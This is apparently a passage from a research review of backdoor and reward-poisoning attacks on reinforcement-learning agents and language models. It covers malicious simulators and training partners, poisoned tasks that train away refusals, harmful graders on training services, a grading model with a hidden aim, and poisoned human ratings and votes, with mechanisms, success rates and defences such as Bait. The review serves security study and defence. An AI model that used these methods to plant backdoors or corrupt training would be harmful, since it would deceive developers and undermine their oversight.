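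A limited budget may also not be the right model for an environment provider. The theory suits an intruder who tampers with somebody else's rewards and wants to change them as little as possible. Some learning algorithms are designed to tolerate limited corruption, but many of their guarantees assume that the attacker fixes the false rewards before seeing what the agent does, whereas a grader always sees the agent's work first. A vendor that writes the grader also has no original rewards to depart from. Attacking a "robust" environment requires giving one behaviour too little reward in every episode throughout training, which is no harder for the vendor than doing it once. The vendor's real constraint is the chance that the customer will check the scores against some independent standard.

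## Backdoors planted through simulators and training partners

A customer who checks every score against an independent standard would still miss some attacks, because not every attack changes the scores. Since about 2019, researchers have planted backdoors in game-playing and robotic agents with less and less access to the training. The first attacks altered both the agent's observations and its rewards. In two studies from 2026, the attacker supplied only a simulator or a training partner, and the agent learned the backdoor even though the reward function was unaltered.

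Researchers evaluate such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trigger produces the action the attacker wants, and by the agent's return (its total reward) in episodes without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate and a normal return, since a developer who sees a normal return has little reason to investigate.

### Rewriting what the agent sees and earns

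Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues published one of the first of these attacks, TrojDRL, and tested it on agents learning to play Atari games. On a small share of training steps, the attacker adds a mark to the image the agent sees and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. BadRL (2024), by Cui, Han and colleagues, makes fewer changes by poisoning only the moments when the target action would do the most harm, and needed to alter just 0.003% of training steps. To find those moments, the attacker first has to train a network on the victim's task, which requires more access than TrojDRL does.

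*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards of this kind do not work everywhere. A later paper from the same group at Northeastern University, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), contains a simple example. At the start of an episode, the target action ends the episode with no reward, while the alternative earns one point at every later step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, those later points are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. An attacker who gives a reward of +c for the target action and −c for the alternative succeeds only if c is greater than 9 − c, so c must exceed 4.5. If γ is 0.99, c must exceed 49.5.

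If c is very large, the agent may learn to take a longer route to meet more triggers, because each one is a chance to collect a bonus. Its ordinary performance then suffers, and the developer may notice.

The SleeperNets attack avoids both problems by waiting until the episode is over. By then the attacker knows what followed each step. They pick a few steps, insert the trigger into the stored observations, and set the reward for each to

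r = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r = 0 − γV(s′) for any other

where V(s′) is the value of everything that came afterwards, which the attacker estimates from the rest of the episode. When the training algorithm adds up the rewards, the later ones cancel the subtracted term. The target action is therefore worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0, whatever the task. In the example, the attacker reports −9 for the alternative, and the 9 points that follow bring its total to zero. A matching correction to the step before the trigger keeps the value of ordinary states as it was.

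Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in this altered problem takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also the best policy for the original task. A better training algorithm therefore makes the attack more effective. In six environments, including robot navigation, simulated driving and stock trading, the attack outperformed earlier attacks while altering less than 0.05% of the agent's observations.

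The attacker in these studies has broken into the computer on which the agent trains. An environment provider has only some of this attacker's abilities. If it scores finished episodes, it can examine the whole episode before choosing a reward, as SleeperNets does. But it cannot add a trigger to observations that the developer has already recorded, so it would have to show the trigger while the episode was running.

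### Keeping rewards within their normal range

Backdoor attacks that alter rewards are conspicuous when the altered rewards fall outside the task's normal range. Rewards in the Atari game Q*bert lie between 0 and 1, but the TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6. A developer can catch this with a rule that flags any reward outside the normal range. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which removes the attack even if no one suspects it.

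With rewards confined to that range, the attacker in the example can offer at most 1 for the target action, and the alternative is still worth 9. Some versions of TrojDRL also force the agent to take the target action during training. Rathbun and colleagues show that this doesn't make the action more valuable; it only gives the agent more experience of how bad the action is.

Adversarial inception falsifies the record of what the agent did. The attacker searches a finished episode for steps that led to a high return, inserts the trigger into the observation at such a step, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. For example, if a car drove straight ahead and did well, the altered record shows that it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. The attacker has to estimate which steps were good, so the practical version of the attack, Q-Incept, trains a separate network to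 do this. Q-Incept reached a 100% success rate in several environments while keeping every reward within the normal range.

Few environment providers can edit a customer's training records, and a developer who kept a separate log of the agent's actions would notice the edits. But a provider who runs the simulated world can get much the same effect by carrying out a different action from the one the agent chose.

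### A simulator that leaves rewards alone

Robotics developers commonly train agents in simulators that somebody else wrote. Popular ones such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code calculates the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask what a malicious simulator author could do without changing or even seeing the rewards. Their attack, Daze, relies on the fact that acting at random works badly for almost every task.

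Most of the time, the malicious simulator behaves correctly, but occasionally it adds a trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as normal. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps and marks the states during those steps so that the agent can tell them from ordinary ones. The attack therefore alters some of what the agent observes as well as how the environment responds to its actions.

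One test task shows how this makes a dangerous action look valuable. A wheeled robot must cross an intersection after another robot has passed. The developer's reward function gives 200 points for reaching the other side and deducts 100 for a collision. Suppose an agent driving carefully can expect 200 points from its present position, and a spell of random driving would reduce this to 120 (an illustrative figure). The trigger appears, and the target action is to accelerate. If the agent brakes, which would normally be right, it loses control for a while and can expect only 120 points. If it accelerates, it sees the same scene again, then brakes, waits, crosses and gets 200 points.

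Accelerating is therefore the best response to the trigger inside the simulator. At a real intersection it would cause a crash, but the agent cannot learn that because the simulator never carries out the acceleration. Every reward accurately reflects what happened in the simulated world.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if acting at random is never part of the best policy, any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator takes the target action at every trigger and is also optimal in the honest version of the task. In the earlier theory, attacks on transitions were weaker than attacks on rewards and sometimes impossible, because the attacker had to make a worse action look better in ordinary states, where the action's real consequences counted against it. Here, triggered states exist only because the attacker created them, so the simulator can separate the target action from its consequences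 in those states and leave the rest of the task intact.

The main experiments used agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that GRPO is based on. The table gives attack success rates in simulation. The first three are standard MuJoCo tasks: Half-Cheetah, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Reacher (a robot arm). In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The last four tasks are Atari games.

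| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | – |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | – |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | – |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | – |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | – |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
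| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The Atari results are impressive because Daze, which had no access to rewards, did nearly as well as the three attacks that had full access. Daze's large lead in the first three rows is less meaningful. In those tasks an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the force on each joint, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for a small number of separate actions. The researchers had to adapt both, and they acknowledge that a better adaptation might have performed better. Q-Incept has no version for continuous actions.

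Daze had little effect on ordinary performance. The largest drop in average return relative to an unpoisoned agent was 11%, in Waiter, where results also varied considerably between runs. SleeperNets succeeded more often than Daze in Intersection, but the agent's ordinary return fell from 238 to 159, which a developer would probably investigate.

The simulator showed the trigger on 1% of steps in the continuous tasks and 0.3% in the Atari games. Random control took up another 0.12% to 2.3% of steps. The punishment's length mattered more than the trigger's frequency. In Hopper, with triggers on 1% of steps, the success rate rose from 40% with the mildest punishment to 96% with the longest. Doubling the triggers to 2% of steps tended to lower the success rate. Daze also worked with two other training algorithms, although with one of them, raising the success rate in Breakout from 74% to 90%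 required triggers on 1% of steps.

In the three MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an extra number appended to the description of the state, and a developer who read that description carefully might wonder what the number was for. The robot tasks used a more realistic trigger, a small object in the camera's view. Rathbun and colleagues point out that robotics developers deliberately add sensor noise and random disturbances to their simulators to prepare agents for the real world. They say an attacker could pass off the triggers and random actions as part of that practice. As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, though they concede that a developer may still miss something.

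The poisoned agents also ran on physical robots. In recorded runs of Intersection, the robot waited its turn when the trigger was absent and drove into the other robot when the trigger was present. In Waiter, the robot swung left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. These runs show that a backdoor learned in simulation can still work on real hardware, but they don't measure how often it does, because the success rates for both tasks come from simulation.

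### A training partner that makes only legal moves

Agents that interact with others often train against ready-made partners, which developers can download. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker acts only as such a partner. It sees the game from its own side and makes legal moves. It cannot alter the victim's observations, rewards or training records, and it does not know which algorithm the victim uses.

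The partner can reward the victim only by losing. Before the attack, the researchers train one policy to play well and another to lose as fast as it can from any position, even against an opponent that is trying not to win. In Pong, the losing policy avoids the ball. In Boxing, it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. The researchers also train a small network to infer the victim's last move from changes on the screen, and it is right more than 99.5% of the time.

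During the victim's training, the partner mostly plays to win, but it occasionally performs the trigger, a short and distinctive sequence of its own moves. If the victim answers with the sequence that the attacker wants, the partner plays to lose until the victim has gained a set amount, then returns to normal play. Otherwise, it resumes normal play at once. The victim learns from the game's unaltered scoring that the wanted response is rewarded. Later, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it to elicit that response.

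In the main experiments, the trigger and the intended response were both pauses of four time steps, and the victim is defenceless while it pauses. The table shows how often the trigger worked after training in three Atari games. It covers two training algorithms, PPO and DQN (a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a lookup table), and two kinds of network, one that saw only the last ten frames of the game and one that also had a memory of earlier frames.

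| Game | PPO, ten frames | PPO, with memory | DQN, ten frames | DQN, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a fall of more than 80% in the victim's return, both come from the best case, Boxing with PPO and memory. In that case, the return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of the game on triggers, but only to 67.9 when it spent 10%. The trigger worked less than 54% of the time in seven of the twelve combinations, and its success rate in Pong never reached 50%.

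The 3% figure that goes with these results is the probability that the partner starts a trigger at a given moment of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps and a spell of deliberate losing may follow, so the attack affects more than 3% of the victim's experience.

Networks with memory were more vulnerable in every comparison. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the response and its reward, because the victim has to connect a pause with points that arrive later. The type of game also mattered. In Boxing, each player's results depend closely on what the other does, so a partner can give rewards quickly, whereas a Pong player can do well while paying little attention to the opponent.

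Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to notice the attack from training statistics, because a victim whose partner deliberately loses a few points looks like one that is learning well. Their table of matching averages comes from runs in which the partner started triggers with a probability of 1%. At 3%, the drop in performance was easier to see in at least one case. A Pong agent with the ten-frame network scored 15.3 against an ordinary opponent, while an agent that had trained with an honest partner scored 18.9.

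The backdoor was hard to remove. One victim trained for 128,000 more steps against honest opponents, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Honest opponents seldom perform the trigger, so the victim has few chances to learn that its response no longer brings reward.

The attack can also work between teammates. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the victim's partner punished it for failing to respond, and the attack had a success rate of about 42%. In a simple pushing game with continuous actions, the rate reached 78%, but the victim's ordinary score fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which a developer would almost certainly have noticed.

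Attackers can also be misled by their own measurements. Liu and colleagues tried to refine a simpler attack by training a network to choose the best moments for triggers. Success rates rose above 80% during the victim's training but were only 12% to 26% in later tests on Pong, well below those of the simpler attack. The network had learned to pick moments when the victim would lose nothing by pausing, so the victim had not learned to pause when doing so would hurt its performance.

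The partner also has a practical weakness, because it must keep count of the points it has given away and switch between policies, which a plain neural network cannot do by itself. A developer who downloaded only the weights would therefore not be running this attack. A partner running on the supplier's own servers would not have this limitation.

### Triggers in a real room

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements on physical hardware. The experiments used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser rangefinder, and the trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The patch lets an attacker control part of the camera image but not the rangefinder readings, which change with the robot's position. An agent trained on one fixed patch may have learned to link it to the readings that accompanied it,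 and so ignore the patch elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to produce many variations of the patch, and altered their size, brightness and contrast to imitate real viewing conditions. They also inserted triggers only at the 5% of training steps with the most influence on the policy. An unpoisoned robot reached its goal without a collision in 91.1% of trials. The poisoned robot did so in 89.1% of trials without the patch, and carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials with it. With the same share of poisoned steps, BadRL succeeded in 57.0% of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5% and SleeperNets in 21.3%. The new attack also ranked first with a second training algorithm, at 76.3%.

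Most of the gain came from using varied patches. With a single fixed patch, the new attack succeeded only 43.4% of the time, similar to the older attacks. SleeperNets succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulated Atari games but 21.3% of the time here. This suggests that success rates in simulation predict real-world results poorly when the attacker cannot control everything the agent senses.

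The attacker in this study has more access than the paper's description implies. In that description, the attacker can only insert triggers into a small share of the training images. But the algorithm also updates the policy directly towards the attacker's chosen manoeuvre whenever the patch is present, which requires control of the training code. The 83.5% figure therefore measures how well a backdoor can survive in a real room, not whether an outside supplier could plant one.

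### Training methods that strengthen or weaken a backdoor

Most of these experiments used plain versions of the training algorithms. Networks that train for a long time on changing data tend to lose the ability to learn anything new, so developers often add techniques to keep them adaptable. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven of these techniques and five combinations of them affect backdoors. The study covered 14,664 cases, using nine simulated control tasks, 47 backdoors and four attacks, with three repetitions of each.

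When the attacker planted the backdoor while the agent was learning its task from scratch, no technique changed the average success rate by more than about 9%. The effects were larger when the attacker took a finished agent, added a backdoor through further training and republished it. Most of the techniques then weakened the backdoor, but they often made the agent worse at its real task. Weight clipping, which stops any connection in the network from becoming too strong, lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17% and ordinary performance by 20%.

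The exception was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding solutions that still work if the network's weights change slightly. In the robotic tasks, it raised the success rate of backdoors added after training from 17.8% to 32.6%, while also improving ordinary performance. Combining SAM with other techniques could raise the success rate further, up to 41.8%, even though some of those techniques weakened backdoors when used alone.

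Ma and colleagues attribute these results to how networks store backdoors, which tend to depend on a few unusually strong connections and are therefore fragile. Weight clipping weakens those connections, so the network has to relearn the backdoor in competition with the ordinary task. SAM steers training towards weights that can change slightly without disrupting the backdoor.

The same work suggests a possible way to detect attacks. Sharpness measures how steeply a network's errors increase when its weights change slightly. During training, backdoor attacks increased the range between its highest and lowest values by 635%, compared with 99% for the size of the weights. A developer could watch for such swings, but Ma and colleagues name two obstacles. Normal sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single threshold to work, and nobody yet knows what else can cause abnormal values. SAM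 creates a third obstacle because it removed nearly all of the extra sharpness, so a developer who used it would lose the warning sign in the case where the backdoor was strongest.

### What carries over to language models

None of these agents was a language model, and most were tiny by comparison. The TurtleBot3's policy has three layers for processing images and two further layers of 256 units, and one graphics card can train it in a working day. It also starts from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned much before it practises in a vendor's environment. The agents in Ma and colleagues' study are a closer comparison in that they were already trained, and backdoors were harder to plant in them. In the robotic tasks without SAM, fewer than one trigger in five worked.

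The basic mechanism of Daze does not depend on robots, however. A supplier of simulated office software could make the export function from the earlier example favour one route only when a certain cue is on the screen, and a grader that works correctly would then teach the agent to respond to the cue. Simulated users and other AI agents could take the role of the sparring partner by being easier to satisfy after the agent gives the response the attacker wants. A language model can usually refer back to everything earlier in the episode, so it resembles the networks with memory, which were more vulnerable.

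The attacker's main difficulty would be getting the agent to produce the target response for the first time. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions and soon finds the right one by chance. In tasks with continuous actions, the simulator generally had to punish the agent on more steps before the agent found the target action, which Rathbun and colleagues attribute to the larger range of possible actions. They made the search easier by shortening the punishment for near misses. A language model has far more possible outputs, so an attacker would need either a target response that the model already gives occasionally or a similar way of rewarding partial success.

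The researchers also chose convenient triggers, usually cues that never occur in the ordinary task, so the published success rates are close to a best case for the attacker. Someone attacking a deployed system would also need a way to show it the trigger. That would be hard with a robot in a locked warehouse but fairly easy with an agent that reads e-mail and web pages from strangers.

Finally, the agents learned only very narrow behavior, either a single action or a four-step pause, whatever the situation. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a robot trained to accelerate at the sight of a certain object would look for another way to cause a collision if its path were blocked. Planting a goal like that would be much harder. But an attacker may not need to, because a software agent can do serious damage with a single action, such as installing a malicious package.

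## False rewards for language models: task sets, graders and user ratings

A language model starts reinforcement learning with abilities and habits that the game-playing agents lacked, including a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Most experiments with false rewards for language models have tried to remove this habit, altogether or only when a trigger is present. It is a convenient target because researchers have standard tests for it, and because a model that usually refuses still complies occasionally, so training can reinforce those compliant responses.

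An outsider can influence a language model's rewards by writing its tasks, running the grader, supplying the model that does the grading, or rating its answers. (A search engine or other service that returns answers during training but sets no reward has a less direct influence.) These roles differ in how much an attacker can achieve and in what signs of the attack the developer could notice.

### Poisoned tasks with an honest grader

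Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can succeed with the tasks alone. A developer who buys mathematics problems is therefore not necessarily safe, even if the answer keys are correct and the grader is the developer's own program. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with verifiable rewards needs no learned grader, the part that attacks on human ratings corrupt. It mentions one attack on GRPO, in which untrusted computers generate some of the model's attempts, but sets it aside because the paper assumes that the developer controls the computers.

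Each of their poisoned tasks combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem that has a checkable answer. The instructions lead the model either to deal with both or to refuse and stop. The grader checks only the answer to the ordinary problem, so the model scores 0 if it refuses, because it has written no answer, and 1 if it complies and also solves the problem. Both scores are correct by the grader's rule. The model learns to comply when it sees instructions of this kind, and they become the trigger.

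Because of this asymmetry, GRPO steadily trains the model away from refusing. Suppose two of eight attempts comply and solve the problem while six refuse. The two each get an advantage of +1.73, and the refusals each get −0.58. Later in training, when six comply and solve it and two refuse, the refusals each get −1.73. GRPO therefore penalizes each refusal more as refusals become rarer.

The attack works only if some attempts comply at the start. Safety training makes harmful answers rare, but Guo and colleagues found that they still appear if one samples a model often enough. To find suitable tasks, they tried candidates on several Llama 3 models, looked for tasks on which attempts both complied and solved the problem, and kept the 200 with the most mixed results. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the finished backdoor worked 59.0% of the time with the full selection, 42.6% when they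 ignored how mixed the results were, and 9.3% when they skipped the check for compliance and correct answers. Tasks chosen with Llama models also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, so a vendor would not need access to the customer's model.

The table shows how adding the 200 tasks to about 8,000 mathematics problems affected Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The safety score combines refusals of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones.

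| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success with the trigger | Safety score without the trigger | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 35.0 | 61.1% |
| After training on clean tasks | 15.6% | 33.5 | 64.7% |
| After training with poisoned tasks added | 67.1% | 33.2 | 65.0% |

The poisoned model learned as much mathematics as the clean one, and its safety score was almost the same. Llama3-8B was more vulnerable, and attack success against it rose from 9.0% to 75.7%. Results for science and programming tasks were similar.

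These success rates overstate how often a single answer is harmful, because Guo and colleagues counted a success if any of eight answers to a request was harmful. If every answer were equally likely to be harmful, a 13% chance per answer would produce the 67.1% rate. The trigger does not guarantee harmful answers, but it makes them far more common. The model's average harmfulness score with the trigger rose from 0.05 to 0.35, on a scale that ends at 1.

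About 200 poisoned tasks were enough at every dataset size Guo and colleagues tried, so success depended on the number of poisoned tasks rather than their share of the data. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve what a model has already learned. Another likely reason is that ordinary mathematics problems never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to stop responding to it.

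Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors in a smaller Qwen model by training it to copy harmful demonstrations. This took only about 50 examples, but the backdoor generalised less well than one learned from rewards. With 200 examples, the copied backdoor worked in 38.9% of tests on harmful agent tasks and malicious programming, which were unlike its training data, while the one learned from rewards worked in 81.9%. On another benchmark, two backdoor defences reduced the copied backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%, but left the reward-learned backdoor's at 57.0% and 61.0%. Guo and colleagues think that copying teaches particular responses to particular prompts, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens the various harmful behaviours that earn the reward.

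The attack's main weakness is that the poisoned tasks are easy to spot. The trigger is a long set of instructions, and every poisoned task contains an openly harmful request, so anyone who read one would probably object to it. A vendor with a commercial aim could be more discreet, for example by writing programming tasks whose tests pass only if the agent uses the vendor's library. Guo and colleagues tested only the removal of refusals and acknowledge that other uses of the method remain unexplored.

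### A grader that the customer writes

On a hosted training service, the environment provider is the customer, who may want a capable model without its safety training. The customer's code chooses the tasks and scores the attempts, while the service generates the attempts and updates the weights. The risk to the service comes from what the customer might do with a model that the service trained and still hosts.

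In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried this on Tinker, a commercial training service. They used harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and scored the answers with a model that gave higher marks to more harmful ones. They say such an attack can cost as little as $20. The table gives the average harmfulness score that a separate judge model assigned to answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

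| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The paper gives the average before training as 0.21, but that is the average of AdvBench and HarmBench alone. The average of all three benchmarks is 1.92, so the overall increase is 64.7 points, not the 66.4 the paper reports, which makes little difference to the result.

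The largest increases were on the two benchmarks that had supplied no training tasks, so the model had learned more than answers to particular requests. Its reasoning changed as well, although the grader scored only final answers. When asked about a certain cyberattack, the original model reasoned that it had to refuse, and the retrained model reasoned about how to help. Huang and colleagues also gave coding tools to a second model, Inkling-Small, and asked it to exploit a known flaw in Linux. It refused before the harmful training and produced attack code afterwards. (Whether such training also changes behaviour that has nothing to do with harmful requests is a separate question.)

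### Testing a grader with known-bad answers

A service cannot inspect a grader that runs on the customer's computer, but it can choose what to send to it. Bait, the defence that Huang and colleagues propose, uses this fact. The service first trains a separate model that answers harmful requests. During the customer's training run, it replaces some of the main model's answers with answers from this harmful model, by default six in each group of 24. The customer cannot tell which are which. When the scores come back, the service calculates

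δ = (average reward of the planted answers) − (average reward of the other answers)

An honest grader should give the planted answers low scores, which makes δ negative. If a grader gives them an average of 8 and the model's own answers an average of 1, δ is 7 and the service treats the grader as rewarding harm. It then reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so training pushes the model away from the answers the customer wanted to reinforce. The service leaves the planted answers out of the update.

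Huang and colleagues tested the defence on their own system, because Tinker does not let customers change how it generates attempts or updates the model. They used Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One task in five was a harmful request, and the rest came from one of three ordinary environments: EZPoints, an arithmetic card game; ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text; and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

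| Ordinary environment | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, with Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| ALFWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In EZPoints, the defence kept harmfulness close to its level before training. Results in the other two environments were less reliable, with spreads of 11.5 and 14.0 points across three runs. Without the defence, the attack seemed less effective on larger models in EZPoints, where an 8-billion-parameter model reached a harmfulness of 11.2, compared with 37.1 for a 2-billion-parameter model. But size is not much protection, since the larger GPT-OSS-20B became very harmful on Tinker, where all the tasks were harmful requests.

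Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful grader had scored. It also falsely flagged about 75% of honest groups early in training. These false alarms did little damage under GRPO because the agent fails nearly every task at first, so all the answers in a group, planted or not, score 0. This makes δ equal to 0, which the rule treats as suspicious, but reversing the sign of a row of zeros changes nothing. The false alarms became less frequent as the agent began to succeed. Bait increased training time by 3.8% and graphics-card memory use by 46.7%. Most of the extra memory was used to keep the harmful model available.

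Huang and colleagues tried to evade the defence with full knowledge of how it works. The defence missed more of the harmful groups, but at the default setting the final model was no more harmful.

A more basic limit is that the service has to know in advance what a bad answer looks like. It can plant answers that help with a crime, because every service wants to prevent those, but it does not know what to plant to guard against an aim it has not thought of, such as a slight bias towards one software library. Recommending a library is also not bad in itself.

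### A grading model with a hidden aim

If the grader is a language model that came from an attacker or has acquired its own aims, it could grade properly while also rewarding something else. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested a simplified version of this at LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI.

The reward in this experiment had three parts: a program that rewarded short answers, the official purpose of the training; a model that checked whether the answers were coherent; and a second model that added 1 for praise of a chosen subject and subtracted 1 for criticism of it. The subject was either the United Kingdom or turkeys. The experiment shows that a reward can teach an official aim and a hidden one together. Because it did not use a corrupted model as the grader, it does not show that such a model would find this kind of reward by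 itself.

A grader can reward praise of the United Kingdom only if the model mentions it. Draganov and colleagues therefore also replaced 25% of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited the model to mention the attack's subject. They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, with GRPO. When asked to choose between the subject and an alternative, the trained model chose the subject more than 40% of the time, up from about 20% before training. The attack for turkeys led the model to name them as its favourite animal, but the attack for the United Kingdom did not lead it to name that as its favourite country.

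The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, also fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Training for short answers may have caused part of this drop, but a developer would want to know why it happened.

Draganov and colleagues then tested three filters that search training prompts for anything unusual. The best filter caught 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys, but none caught more than 11% of the comparable prompts about the United Kingdom, and random deletion removed 7%. The filters probably did worse on the United Kingdom because ordinary prompts mention it often and almost never mention turkeys. When they retrained on the filtered prompts, the attack favoring the United Kingdom was weaker, but it was about as weak after random deletion. They concede that chance variation between training runs could explain the improvement.

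Unusual prompts can also be legitimate. Draganov and colleagues tested the unusual-word filter on a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach refusal. At a setting meant to produce 10% false alarms, it flagged 77.6% of the dataset. None of the filters examines the scores, so they can detect this attack only through the accompanying prompts.

### Corrupting the ratings that a grader learns from

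Researchers have also corrupted grading models by tampering with the human ratings they learn from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a grading model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then trains on the grading model's scores. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a hostile rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and always marks the more harmful answer as better.

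Their grader was easy to corrupt. With the trigger present, the share of pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher fell from 75% to 44% when they poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), and to about 30% when they poisoned 4%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed normal even when they poisoned 10% of the data, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

The backdoor did not pass easily from the grader to the main model. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, before the final model reliably responded to the trigger. A rater influences only the grader and cannot choose or directly score what the main model writes in the second stage. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer would reuse the raters' prompts in that stage, so that the main model would be trained on prompts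 containing the trigger. Less poison was enough when training lasted longer or when the attacker targeted only one harmful topic. Guo and colleagues repeated the method alongside poisoned demonstrations and poisoned tasks, and found it the least effective of the three.

Random mistakes by honest raters can also distort a grader. *CleanRM* (2026) found that graders trained on noisy ratings memorize the errors and produce biased scores, and that GRPO then trains the main model on those scores without correcting them. In its examples, models trained with such graders complied with harmful requests that a model trained with a corrected grader refused. A developer who finds a distorted grader therefore cannot assume that someone attacked it.

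*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses an optimization problem like those of Rakhsha and colleagues to find the fewest ratings an attacker must reverse to move the grader to a chosen reward function. According to the paper, the attacker can reach only behaviours that are optimal under some reward function the grader can represent. A simple grader therefore puts some targets out of reach, as in the theory of linear environments.

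Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a lower bound for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate grader. They analyse a simplified policy whose choices depend on a weighted sum of an answer's features. Reversing the label of comparison i changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by

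vᵢ = oᵢβ(ψ(chosen or rejected answer 1) − ψ(answer 2))

Here oᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the rater preferred, ψ gives the features of each answer, and β is a setting of the algorithm. The change is the same whatever the policy has learned so far. The attacker therefore has to find a set of reversals whose changes add up to the opposite of g†, the gradient that the honest data would produce at the target policy. Because features have a length of at most 1, no single reversal can contribute more than 2β, and so

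number of reversals ≥ ‖g†‖ / 2β

If β is 0.1 and ‖g†‖ is 2, the attacker must reverse at least ten labels. The attack may fail even with no limit on reversals, because the attacker in this analysis can reverse only comparisons already in the dataset, and these may not add up to the required change. Yang and colleagues also prove that attacks of a given size are impossible under certain conditions, which are easiest to meet when each label has a small effect and different labels push in different directions.

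They tested their search methods on 50 comparisons from a public dataset, using a target policy they knew they could reach by reversing seven of the comparisons. Both methods found all seven. The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the target. The test confirms that the search works, but it gives little evidence of how often a real attacker would find a useful target within reach. The policy was also much simpler than a language model.

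### What one user's votes can do

Professional raters usually work under contract, but anyone with an account can vote on a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what a single user could achieve using only requests and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

Such a user cannot write the answer they want the model to learn, but they can phrase a request so that the model gives the false answer about half the time and the true one otherwise, then vote for the false one. The phrasing gets the model to produce the false answer in the first place. The even split also helps because a model that already gave the false answer every time would have little left to learn. This method of eliciting answers worked on GPT-5, which gave the intended answer in 43% of trials, but the training experiments used only two much smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters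 each.

In the main experiments, the attacker cast 200 of the 2,000 votes used to train the model. Training used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had included the real question in each request. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's general ability hardly changed.

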